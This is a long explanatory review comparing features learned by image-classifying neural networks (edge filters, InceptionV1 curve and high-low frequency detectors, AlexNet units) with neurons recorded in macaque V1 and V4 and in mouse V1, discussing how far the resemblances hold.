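Olshausen and Field started with 192 random blocks and 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. For each patch, the program held the blocks fixed and found the best amount of each. Every hundred patches, it adjusted the blocks to reduce the error. After about 400,000 patches, most of the blocks were small, striped and oriented, and together they covered a range of positions, angles and stripe widths.

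They also compared the blocks' measurements with those of simple cells. The blocks were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Each block responded to a range of stripe widths that averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a factor of two), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field called this reasonably similar, which seems fair, though their blocks are stubbier.

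Principal component analysis, an older method, does not produce cortex-like filters from the same kind of photographs. It finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible, but most of them spread over the whole patch and resemble no known receptive field in cortex. Olshausen and Field note that it gives identical-looking patterns for scrambled images, which contain waves of the same strengths as natural images but with random phases. Edges exist only where the phases of many waves line up, so a method that does not use phase cannot find them.

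Independent component analysis also learns oriented edge filters from natural images. It finds blocks whose amounts are as statistically independent as possible. The two methods are closely related, because Olshausen and Field wanted sparse amounts partly to make them more independent. A simulated network of spiking neurons can also learn the full range of simple-cell shapes, with rules that use only the information available at each synapse.

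Nearly any system that learns an efficient description of photographs will have edge filters, whatever it does with them afterwards. A network's edge filters are therefore poor evidence that it recognises objects as an animal does, because it would almost certainly have them even if it recognised objects differently.

The complex Gabor units are slightly better evidence, since Olshausen and Field's method did not account for complex cells. But an object's edge may be dark against light or light against dark, and any classifier that has to find that edge benefits from ignoring the difference.

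### How well networks predict V1 neurons

Measuring how well a model predicts the responses of V1 neurons to new photographs is a stricter test than looking for a resemblance between pictures of filters. Cadena and colleagues showed two awake macaques 1,450 photographs, along with textures synthesised from them, for 60 milliseconds each, and analysed 166 neurons that responded reliably. They scored each model by the share of *explainable variance* it predicted. Explainable variance is the part of the variation in spike counts that comes from the image and not from random differences between showings.

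| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, followed by a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| First layer of VGG-19 | 31% |
| Hand-built bank of Gabor filters, with sums of squares | 45.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network fitted to the neurons | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

VGG-19 is a classifier with 16 convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. Its fifth layer predicted V1 responses much better than its first, although the first layer's filters resemble V1 receptive fields. Receptive field size explains some of this difference, since units in the first layer receive input from only a tiny part of the image. Cadena and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the images enlarged and shrunk. The best layer changed with image size, as they expected, but no combination of layer and image size beat the fifth layer at the original size.

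The classifier outperformed the hand-built Gabor bank by only six percentage points and left almost half of the explainable variance unaccounted for. The gain was no larger for simple cells than for complex ones, or for sharply tuned cells than for broadly tuned ones. Cadena and colleagues suspected that the Gabor bank lacked some general operation, perhaps dividing each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours.

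Cadena and colleagues also concluded that V1 needs at least four nonlinear processing steps, but later work casts doubt on this. Miao and Tong (2023), in *Convolutional neural network models of neuronal responses in macaque V1*, argue for "limited non-linear processing". Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, fitted a network with two convolutional layers to Cadena's recordings and predicted 56 per cent of the explainable variance. In mice, two layers predicted 71 per cent. They could cut the first layer to 16 filters with little loss, and these were Gabor-like or had a centre that contrasted with its surround. Kindel and colleagues also got their best predictions with two layers, using 355 other macaque neurons, and outperformed models based on a VGG network, wavelets and sparse coding.

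These two-layer networks learned from the neurons' responses, not from object labels. Their success suggests that the fifth layer of VGG-19 matches V1 because VGG-19 uses several small layers to compute what another network could compute in two. If so, a layer's number is a poor guide to which part of the brain it corresponds to.

### Hand-built models against deep networks

Networks trained on recognition have improved enormously since VGG-19, but they may not have become more like V1. The evidence comes from *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, a conference abstract for a talk at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting in May 2026. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026) compared a range of deep networks with HMAX, which Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999. HMAX belongs to the line of cortical models that began with Fukushima (*Computer Vision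 and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, 2026). Its first filters are Gabors chosen by its designers, and it imitates complex cells by taking the largest of neighbouring responses.

Mendki and colleagues used fMRI recordings of V1 from eight people who had looked at the same 515 photographs. For each model they picked the layer that agreed best with V1, and they measured agreement in three ways:

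- In representational similarity analysis, they worked out how differently a system responds to each pair of photographs, and compared the model's set of differences with the brain's. HMAX came first.
- In pairwise matching, they paired individual units with individual voxels. HMAX was indistinguishable from the best model.
- In ridge regression, they predicted each voxel from a weighted sum of the model's outputs. The abstract does not claim a lead for HMAX here.

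Overall, they report that the most modern networks were no better than HMAX as models of V1, though they were better models of IT. This need not contradict Cadena's result, because a weighted sum can use a network's useful features and ignore the rest, whereas representational similarity analysis includes all the features without reweighting them. Hand-built models also remain competitive in comparisons with single macaque neurons. When researchers tested networks with the gratings and textures that physiologists use, some layers came close to V1's spread of tuning for orientation and stripe width, but an optimised classical model of V1 came closer than any network.

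Results from fMRI can depend heavily on the method of analysis. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, reported that a small network with random weights resembled human V1 more than a trained copy did, with a score of 0.053 against 0.022. Describing each photograph by a single number for its brightness gave a score of 0.054. In a follow-up preprint, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger analysed the same data in 28 ways. The untrained network scored higher in 5 analyses and the trained one in 9, and there was no clear difference in the other 14.

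With ridge regression, the trained network consistently performed better, both in those data and in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Mendki and colleagues used. But a simple measure of brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. Mendki and colleagues mention no such baseline in their abstract, so HMAX's lead may partly reflect how closely its outputs follow the contrast of each photograph.

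## Curve detectors and shape-tuned neurons in area V4

Some units in InceptionV1, a few layers above its edge filters, respond to curves. In monkeys, some V4 neurons respond to the curved parts of an object's outline. These findings are similar, but the units and neurons have different tuning, and the only direct comparison used a network other than InceptionV1.

### Ten curve units in InceptionV1

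The best-studied curve units are ten channels in a layer called 3b, each with its own preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues describe the preferred stimulus as a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels and different colours on its two sides. Their team at OpenAI expected to understand these units in a week but spent months on them. The team chose curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw.

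Feature visualisation produced curves for every unit, even when the team added a term that rewarded differences between the images.

Next they looked at how the units responded to photographs. Unit 379 gave an output above zero in only 11 per cent of cases. It responded most strongly to photographs containing clean curves at the expected angle, and weakly to those containing flatter or slightly rotated curves. Straight lines tended to leave it close to its threshold, and curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation pushed it furthest below. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks. To check, the team traced its responses back to the units in the layer below that had caused them, and found that it was responding to the curve of the clock's rim.

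Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, also sorted more than 800 photographs by eye without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Nearly all the strongest responses were to photographs he had labelled as curves. He often saw no curve in the photographs that produced weak responses, which are far more common. When the team weighted responses by their size as well as their frequency, perfect and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's output. Labelling error explains some of the other 45 per cent, because tracing the responses revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

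Photographs rarely contain isolated curves of known size, so the team drew their own, following experiments in which physiologists had looked for curve-selective neurons. The best drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response depended strongly on orientation and much less on radius. Even a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produced a partial response within a narrow band of angles. Sharp corners produced a weak response that grew as the team rounded them. Colour and brightness made little difference. One weakness was that changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see sometimes altered the response by several standard deviations.

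Finally, the team rotated photographs that excited one of the units. As that unit's response fell, the response of the unit tuned to the next orientation rose. Together the ten units covered most of the circle, with two large gaps and some smaller ones.

### Building a curve from edges

A curve is a chain of short edges whose angle changes steadily, so a network can detect a curve by combining edge detectors. Suppose a unit receives input from five edge detectors placed along an arc, with preferred angles of 40°, 20°, 0°, −20° and −40°. Each detector outputs 10 for an edge at its preferred angle and 1 less for every 4 degrees of error, down to zero. The curve unit adds the five outputs with equal weights and has a bias of −20.

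| Stimulus | Edge angles at the five places | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arc | 40°, 20°, 0°, −20°, −40° | 50 | 30 |
| Gentler arc | 20°, 10°, 0°, −10°, −20° | 35 | 15 |
| Matching arc, turned by 20° | 60°, 40°, 20°, 0°, −20° | 25 | 5 |
| Straight line | 0° at all five | 20 | 0 |
| Arc that bends the other way | −40°, −20°, 0°, 20°, 40° | 10 | 0 |

This imaginary unit tolerates a change of radius better than a small rotation, as the real ones do.

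InceptionV1 needs several layers to do the same job. Gabor filters feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and small curves, which feed the curve units in 3b. Curve units in the layer before 3b still respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, but the more selective units in 3b do not. Each connection from an earlier curve unit to a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights in this grid trace the curve. In the layer after 3b, units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take their input from the curve units as one would expect. The team could not explain many of the smaller weights.

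To test whether the team had understood the main mechanisms by which the network detects curves, one member wrote a replacement without consulting the trained weights. According to *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a small Python program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units over five layers, though most of the weights belonged to rotated copies of the same few patterns. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares how the hand-written and trained units respond to drawn curves, and reports that the hand-written units "approximate" the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written units coped less well with varied colours and textures. The team had therefore worked out how the network detects a curve on a plain background, but not everything that lets it find one in a photograph.

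### When feature visualisation misleads

Ordinary pictures seldom drive a unit close to the peak response that its feature visualisation produces. Suppose a unit sums two groups of inputs, one contributing up to 10 for a curve and the other up to 100 for a speckled pattern that never occurs in photographs. Gradient ascent will probably produce speckles, although the unit acts as a curve detector on every photograph it processes. Conversely, the visualisation may show a perfect curve while something else causes most of the unit's weaker responses.

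Neither mistake is likely for the curve units, because the other tests do not depend on gradient ascent. A speckle detector would not respond more strongly to a corner as it became rounder, and a second large group of inputs would have shown up in the weights. Olah and colleagues do accept that some other stimulus might excite the units rarely or weakly.

That defence covers ten units. For most others, researchers have only a feature visualisation and the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. The OpenAI team consider the two together strong evidence, partly because months of checking did not overturn their first impression of the curve units. But curves are unusually easy to draw and to trace through the weights, so this success is weaker evidence about units deeper in the network, where a misleading visualisation would be harder to detect.

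### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in the family's coverage were odd, since photographs contain curves at every angle. The team had noticed "double curve" units that respond to two very different orientations and suggested that these help fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found the missing orientations by looking at combinations of units instead of single ones. A network can represent a feature as a pattern of activity over several units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. To find such patterns, Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that describes the activity x of a layer as

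x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern over the layer's units, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that pattern present. Training favours descriptions in which most of the amounts are zero. This is close to the method that Olshausen and Field used on photographs, applied to the activity of units instead of the brightness of pixels.

Gorton's autoencoder for layer 3b had eight times as many patterns as the units it described. She tested the patterns on the OpenAI team's drawn curves. Some closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles where no single unit did. One double-curve unit, number 359, split mainly into three patterns, one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the method. When she strengthened the penalty on non-zero amounts,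 it shrank and the two single-curve patterns grew, which is consistent with her suspicion.

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. She also trained each autoencoder on only one branch of the layer, a group of units with the same filter size. In a later check on all of 3b, even the most concentrated pattern had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on the branch that contains the known curve units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers as well.

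A researcher who matches single units to single neurons in the brain could conclude that the network lacks a curve detector at some angle when the detector is spread over several units. Researchers who record from V4 with an electrode, one neuron at a time, could likewise miss a detector spread over several neurons.

### What V4 neurons respond to

In 2001 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor published recordings from 109 V4 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys 51 simple closed shapes, made by joining convex and concave segments of different sharpness, each at up to eight rotations. Many neurons responded to any shape that had a certain kind of curve in a certain place on its outline, such as a sharp point on the left.

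Their model of this tuning treats a shape as a list of boundary segments. Segment j has a curvature cⱼ, from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp convexity, and an angular position aⱼ, its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

R = k · maxⱼ [ exp(−(cⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(aⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

where μ_c and μ_a are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how far a segment can depart from them, and k sets the overall scale. Because of the maximum, only the best segment counts. For one well-fitted neuron, the preferred curvature was 1.0 with a spread of 0.39, and the preferred position was 180° (the left side) with a spread of 23°. A shape with a sharp point on the left gives the full response k. If the shape turns by 45 degrees, the point's contribution falls to exp(−45²/(2 × 23²)), or about 15 per cent of k. If the point stays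 on the left but its curvature drops to 0.5, the contribution is about 44 per cent.

A simpler explanation is that V4 neurons might respond to the waves that make up a picture rather than to curves. Any picture is a sum of waves of different widths and angles, and a V4 neuron might add up the strengths of certain waves and ignore their phases, much as the ideal complex cell does. Such a neuron would respond to the same shape wherever it appeared, as V4 neurons tend to. Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, tested this *spectral* model on the 2001 recordings.

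Oleskiw and colleagues tested whether V4 neurons are spectral, meaning that they respond only to the width, angle and strength of the waves that make up an image. Turning an image by 180 degrees leaves these properties unchanged, so a spectral neuron must respond equally to a shape with a point on the left and the same shape with the point on the right. Some neurons respond alike to a shape at every rotation, for instance because of its area, so they used the other rotations as a baseline. For 68 of the 109 neurons, the responses to a shape and its half-turn were about as similar as the responses to any two rotations. A few neurons responded almost equally to a shape and its half-turn, but simulated spectral neurons with realistic noise showed far more similarity than the recorded ones.

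Oleskiw and colleagues also fitted both models to three-quarters of the data and predicted the rest. The spectral model had 153 weights, whereas a version of the curvature model that included the neighbouring segments had nine parameters. The spectral model fitted the training data better, but the curvature model predicted the remaining data better for 77 of the 109 neurons. The spectral model did not outperform the curvature model on any of the 20 neurons that the curvature model predicted best. The neurons that suited the spectral model were mostly selective for the overall orientation of a shape.

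Curvature tuning in V4 is real, but the model leaves much unexplained. The median correlation between a neuron's responses and the predictions of its fitted curvature model was 0.48, so the model accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in a typical neuron's responses, although noise in the recordings lowers that figure. The model also doesn't explain how a brain could compute the curvature and position of each segment from an image, because someone has to measure these and supply them as inputs.

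### The monkeys' shapes shown to AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave AlexNet the same test as the monkeys. They showed it 362 white-on-black images made from the 51 shapes and fitted the curvature model to each unit. They analysed 22,096 units and excluded those that responded to far fewer or far more of the shapes than V4 neurons do. Thirteen per cent of units did not respond to any shape.

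AlexNet had learned only from photographs, but many of its units fitted the model well. From the second layer up, the median correlation with the model was somewhat higher than in V4, and the best units fitted it about as well as the best neurons. Part of the network's advantage comes from its lack of noise. After Pospisil and colleagues corrected for the neurons' variability, the median was higher in V4 than in any layer.

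A good fit at one position is not enough, because V4 neurons keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues compared the network with 39 V4 neurons from a separate study, using the score

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and both sums run over every pair of different positions. With two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation. If three shapes produce responses of 10, 6 and 2 at the centre and 5, 3 and 1 to one side, the score is 1, because the order and proportions are the same even though the responses have halved. If the responses to one side are 1, 3 and 5, the score is −1.

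Position tolerance rose steeply with depth, and only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had medians near or above that of V4. Unit 113 in the second layer shows why testing position tolerance matters. With a physiologist's shapes and curvature model, the unit's correlation with the model was 0.78, and the fit suggested a V4-like boundary detector tuned to sharp points at the upper left. But when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response stayed at 87 per cent of its maximum while its preferences among the shapes changed almost completely. Tests with photographs showed that the unit responds to lines at one angle, and the shapes with a point at the upper left happened to contain long edges at that angle.

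The unit closest to V4 on both measures was in the seventh layer. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the curvature model and a position score of 0.91. A hypothetical neuron with the best V4 value on each measure would have 0.80 and 0.97. In a random sample of 100 units from the seventh layer, only a few came close to this hypothetical neuron, but many were better than the average V4 neuron. Most units in a similar sample from the second layer were much further from it.

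An untrained copy of AlexNet did far worse. About 14 per cent of its units had correlations above 0.5 with the curvature model, but none reached the upper part of the range found in V4 or in the trained network. Its position tolerance fell even more, and units in its last three layers very rarely exceeded the trained network's median for the same layers. The design of a convolutional network gives some tolerance to small shifts, but a single unit keeps its shape preferences over larger shifts only if training has produced suitable weights.

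### How the units differ from the neurons

Pospisil and colleagues examined which photographs most activated the ten most V4-like units in each layer. Second-layer units responded to lines and textures, whether or not these belonged to an object's outline. From the third to the fifth layer, units more often responded to parts of outlines. One responded to the rounded lower edge of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Units in the last three layers still preferred certain shapes but responded much more strongly to photographs. The best photograph produced four to five times the response of the best shape in the sixth and seventh layers, and more than eight times in the eighth. Pospisil and colleagues concluded that these late units combine shape with texture, colour and background, and that the middle layers are better models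 of V4, even though the highest combined score came from the seventh layer.

They also matched neurons with units directly, without using the curvature model. The best unit in AlexNet predicted responses better than the curvature model for 53 of the 109 neurons, and the model did better for the other 56. Only 21 of these differences were statistically significant, split almost evenly between the units and the model. The two mostly explained the same part of the neurons' behaviour, so AlexNet's units also fail to explain much of what the model misses in V4.

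Other known properties of V4 neurons remained untested in the network. Curvature-tuned neurons tolerate some change in a shape's size and keep their selectivity across many colours. They also respond less to accidental contours, such as the edge where one object covers another. This last property could distinguish the two systems, because responding to any contour of the right form does not require identifying which object the contour belongs to.

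The distinction between convex and concave contours also separates the curve units of InceptionV1 from V4 neurons. An arch-shaped contour may be the convex top of a ball or the concave underside of a bridge. A V4 neuron tuned to a convexity at the top of an object should respond to the ball but not the bridge. The OpenAI team report that curve units respond regardless of colour and brightness, so a curve unit should respond to both. V4 neurons are also tuned to how sharp a curve is, whereas curve units respond to a wide range of radii. The positive weights of a curve unit lie along one arc, so it probably has less position tolerance than a V4 neuron, though the convolutional layer compensates by repeating the unit at every position.

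The feature visualisations of curve units also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. When other researchers searched for images that strongly excite a V4 neuron in a macaque, one of the most effective was a round shape with lines sticking out of it. The OpenAI team call this weak evidence that the same thing happens in brains, which is fair because it comes from a single neuron. Nobody knows why the lines appear in the network.

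Curvature tuning is also fairly easy to obtain. In 2007, Cadieu and colleagues published a hand-built model that combines oriented segments. It predicted the V4 recordings about as well as the curvature model did, although it had not learned to recognise objects. It was less tolerant of changes in position than AlexNet's deeper layers. A researcher who finds that a unit fits the V4 curvature model therefore knows little about what the unit does until she also tests it with shapes in different positions and with photographs. For the ten units in InceptionV1, V4 was more useful as a source of experiments than as evidence that the units detect curves, since the drawn curves, the weights and the hand-written copy had already provided that evidence.

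## High-low frequency detectors and two-part neurons in the mouse

Physiologists had described curve-selective neurons long before anyone studied the curve units of InceptionV1. The order was reversed for high-low frequency detectors, another group of units in the same network. Researchers reported in January 2021 that these units respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one, and neuroscientists later described neurons with a similar preference in the primary visual cortex (V1) of the mouse.

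*Spatial frequency* is the number of light-dark cycles in a given width of the image. Fur and printed text have a high spatial frequency, while smooth or blurred surfaces have a low one.

### Fifteen units in InceptionV1

High-low frequency detectors are in layer 3a, directly before the layer that contains the ten curve units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) reports fifteen of them, found while cataloguing the network's early layers. Each unit's feature visualisation shows a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. When the team added a term that rewarded differences between the visualisations, the patterns varied but the contrast in frequency remained.

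The photographs that most excited the units often showed a detailed object in focus against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. The units therefore detect a change in frequency, whether or not an object ends there.

To measure tuning, Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine pattern on one side of a dividing line and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the line and, separately, the ratio between the two frequencies. Varying the ratio showed how large the difference had to be for a unit to respond, and whether the unit kept its preferred angle. Each unit responded clearly best to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle, so a unit for "fine on the left" is different from a unit for "fine on the right".

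### How the network builds and uses them

A network could build such a detector in two ways. It could combine earlier units that already respond to a frequency change at a particular angle, or it could take earlier units that respond to fine or coarse patterns at any angle and weight them differently on each side. The weights show that InceptionV1 mostly does the second. Some units in the preceding layer excite unit 110 from the left and inhibit it from the right, and others do the opposite. The same two groups of earlier units feed into all fifteen detectors.

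Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. For one detector, the approximation is

W(x, y, k) ≈ s_H(x, y) · h_k + s_L(x, y) · l_k

where W(x, y, k) is the weight from earlier unit k at position (x, y). The numbers h_k and l_k state how strongly unit k belongs to each group. They are never negative, and they are the same for all the detectors. The maps s_H and s_L show where each group excites or inhibits this particular detector. When the team tested the two groups with textures of a single frequency, one group responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and the angle of the texture made little difference. The two maps were close to opposites, so that one group excites the detector wherever the other inhibits it.

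An imaginary detector for "fine on the left" shows how this works. Let F and C be the responses of the fine and coarse groups on each side, from 0 to 10, and let the output be

r = max(0, F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

| Image | F left | F right | C left | C right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
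| Fine on both sides | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain white left, plain black right | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row is a strong edge, but both sides are coarse, so the detector ignores it.

InceptionV1 passes signals between these two layers through a small number of intermediate channels, which may be one reason the weights split so neatly into two groups. But Schubert and colleagues found the same two groups in networks without this bottleneck, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

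In the next layer, the detectors mainly contribute to units that respond to the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units with the largest weights from the detectors, eight take part in boundary detection. For example, unit 345 detects vertical boundaries. It has strong positive weights from detectors of a frequency change across a vertical line, and also takes input from units for edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. It responds regardless of which side has the higher frequency, just as a complex Gabor unit responds regardless of which side is dark. Some other units have negative weights from the detectors, which lets them respond to unbroken surfaces. These conclusions come from reading the weights, and ablating the detectors would show how much the boundary units depend on them.

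Schubert and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places also had a few likely candidates. Because the feature turned up so often, they wondered whether it was common in natural vision too.

### The inception loop

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied mouse V1 with a method called an *inception loop*. Experimenters record from neurons, train a model to predict their responses, use the model to design new images, and show those images to the same neurons.

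On the first day, an awake mouse with its head held still saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. The experimenters used calcium imaging to record thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1. They showed 100 of the photographs ten times each to measure how consistently each neuron responded.

The experimenters trained a *digital twin* on the recordings overnight. The twin is a convolutional network with three layers that all the neurons share, followed by a separate weighted sum for each neuron. Smaller networks correct for the mouse's eye movements and for changes in its running speed and pupil size, which also affect V1. The experimenters trained four copies of the twin, starting from different random weights, and averaged their predictions.

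To allow for the neurons' variability, Ding and colleagues scored the twin by a normalised correlation:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to the 100 repeated photographs, which the experimenters kept out of the training. CC_max is the highest correlation any model could reach, estimated from how much a neuron's responses varied between showings. If CC_abs is 0.6 and CC_max is 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The median score across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was 0.71. Squaring it gives about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the twin accounts for roughly half of the variation that the photographs cause.

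Gradient ascent on the twin then found each neuron's *most exciting input*, starting from an image of noise and taking 1,000 steps. The procedure smoothed each change and held the overall contrast fixed, because otherwise it could have raised the response by adding meaningless speckle or increasing the contrast.

A single image cannot show what a neuron ignores, such as the phase of a grating in the case of an ideal complex cell. Ding and colleagues therefore made 20 images for each neuron, which they call *varied exciting inputs*, by minimising

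L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and r_MEI is the predicted response to the most exciting input. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85 per cent of the peak, so an image at 80 per cent adds 0.05 and one at 90 per cent adds nothing. The second term rewards a large distance d, measured in pixel brightness, between the two most similar images. Using the closest pair instead of the average keeps the images from forming a few tight clusters. For each neuron, the experimenters chose the largest λ that still kept every image above 85 per cent.

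They first tested the method on simulated neurons with known properties. As expected, it produced 20 nearly identical images for simulated simple cells and gratings with different phases for simulated complex cells.

On the second day, the same mice saw the new, varied images. In 500 neurons from eight mice, these images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting input. Ding and colleagues call this close to the predicted 85 per cent, but the shortfall was statistically significant, so the neurons are somewhat less tolerant than the twin. The images were still unusually effective, since the twin predicted that only 0.17 per cent of 41 million patches of photographs would exceed even 64 per cent of a neuron's peak response.

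For each neuron, the experimenters also made control images that were closer, pixel by pixel, to the most exciting input than any of the varied images were. Controls made by changing the image randomly produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and natural patches produced 63 per cent. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change, but even smaller changes of other kinds weaken their response considerably.

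### Receptive fields in two parts

For some neurons, the images were almost identical, and for a small number they varied only in phase. For many others, one part of the image stayed the same across the set while the other part showed different pieces of the same texture. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*, and a University of Göttingen press release calls the cells "two-part neurons".

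To test this description, Ding and colleagues built images directly from it:

image = m_V · T + m_F · MEI

The mask m_F keeps the fixed part of the most exciting input, and the mask m_V fills the rest of the receptive field with a randomly chosen piece of a larger texture T, optimised so that a piece from any part of it would excite the neuron. In the mice, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the unrestricted varied images. Images that used the texture for the whole receptive field produced only 31 per cent.

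The variable part contributed more to the response than the fixed part. Removing the variable part from the most exciting input reduced the response to 33 per cent, while removing the fixed part reduced it to 74 per cent. The response also depended on the particular patterns shown. Replacing the texture with another neuron's texture reduced it to 74 per cent, and putting random natural patches in the fixed part reduced it to 55 per cent.

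Several errors could make an ordinary neuron look partly shift-tolerant. If the mouse moved its eyes, the image would land on different parts of the receptive field, and a neuron that responds to a pattern at only one position might seem to respond at several. The experimenters trained separate models on trials with different amounts of eye movement and got much the same result. A calcium signal might also mix the activity of two neighbouring neurons, so they recorded spikes in six mice with Neuropixels probes, thin shafts that carry many electrodes, and found a similar degree of two-part tolerance in single neurons. They also ruled out the usual arrangement of a centre and a contrasting surround, because neither part had a consistent position relative to the classical receptive field.

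Ding and colleagues compared the spatial frequencies of the two parts by replacing the fixed pattern in each two-part image with more of the texture. If this raised the median spatial frequency, the texture was finer than the fixed pattern. By this measure, 76.5 per cent of 1,200 neurons preferred a finer pattern in the variable part than in the fixed part. The same procedure produced only a marginal difference in simulated simple and complex cells.

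The next tests used photographs of birds that people had already outlined. Ding and colleagues used the twin to find the most effective crops for each neuron. In these crops, the border between bird and background matched the division in the receptive field better than in random crops. They then replaced each bird and its background with gratings. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, the most effective crop contained a border between two gratings. The gratings differed in frequency alone for 39.2 per cent of the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. In total, about 78 per cent preferred a frequency difference and about 60 per cent an orientation difference, so frequency is only part of what these neurons respond to. The grating test was run only on the twin, not on the mice.

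Andreas Tolias of Stanford University, the study's senior author, says in the press release that such signals are "precisely the kinds" needed to separate an object from its background. But the experiments did not test whether mice use these neurons to do so.

### Whether the network finding came into the search

The mouse experimenters' earlier abstracts suggest that they were not looking for a counterpart to the network units, although the report on those units was already public when the mouse work first appeared. The conference abstract *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) describes neurons that tolerate phase shifts in one part of the receptive field, but mentions neither frequency differences nor network units.

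A year later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023) included the frequency difference in the abstract of their first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, but did not mention network units there. They had added the comparison with network units to the abstract by April 2025, when they posted a revision under the same title. They wrote that their findings suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", and in the discussion they noted a "striking resemblance" to the network units.

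In the published paper, Ding and colleagues removed the comparison from the abstract. They write in the discussion that the property "closely parallels" the network units and may be common to both kinds of system. This weaker wording fits the evidence better, because neither version includes a test that compares the units with the neurons.

The experimenters therefore probably noticed the resemblance after they had described the neurons. The search selected only for strong responses and variety, so it did not favour frequency differences. However, Ding and colleagues adapted their method from a technique for making varied feature visualisations of network units.

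Because of this order of events, the experimenters had no reason to describe the neurons in a way that fitted the network, which makes the match stronger evidence. But they could have noted a likeness to any of the many features that researchers had described in networks, so an accidental match is more likely than if they had predicted this one.

### How close the match is

The network units and the mouse neurons both respond to a fine pattern beside a coarse one, and their preferred photographs often contain the border of an object. They differ mainly in what variation they tolerate. Each mouse neuron responds to many pieces of a texture on its fine side but usually needs a particular pattern on its coarse side. When Ding and colleagues let the pattern vary on both sides, the twin's predicted response fell to 69 per cent of its level for the two-part images.

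The network units probably have no such asymmetry. Their fine and coarse inputs both respond to patterns at almost any angle, and the weights on the two sides are nearly equal and opposite, so a unit should accept varied coarse patterns as well as varied fine ones. Researchers could check this inference from the weights by generating 20 varied images for each of the fifteen units and measuring how much each side changes. They could also show mice the drawings that Schubert and colleagues used, with different angles and frequency ratios. These two experiments would show whether the units and the mouse neurons have the same tuning under the same stimuli.

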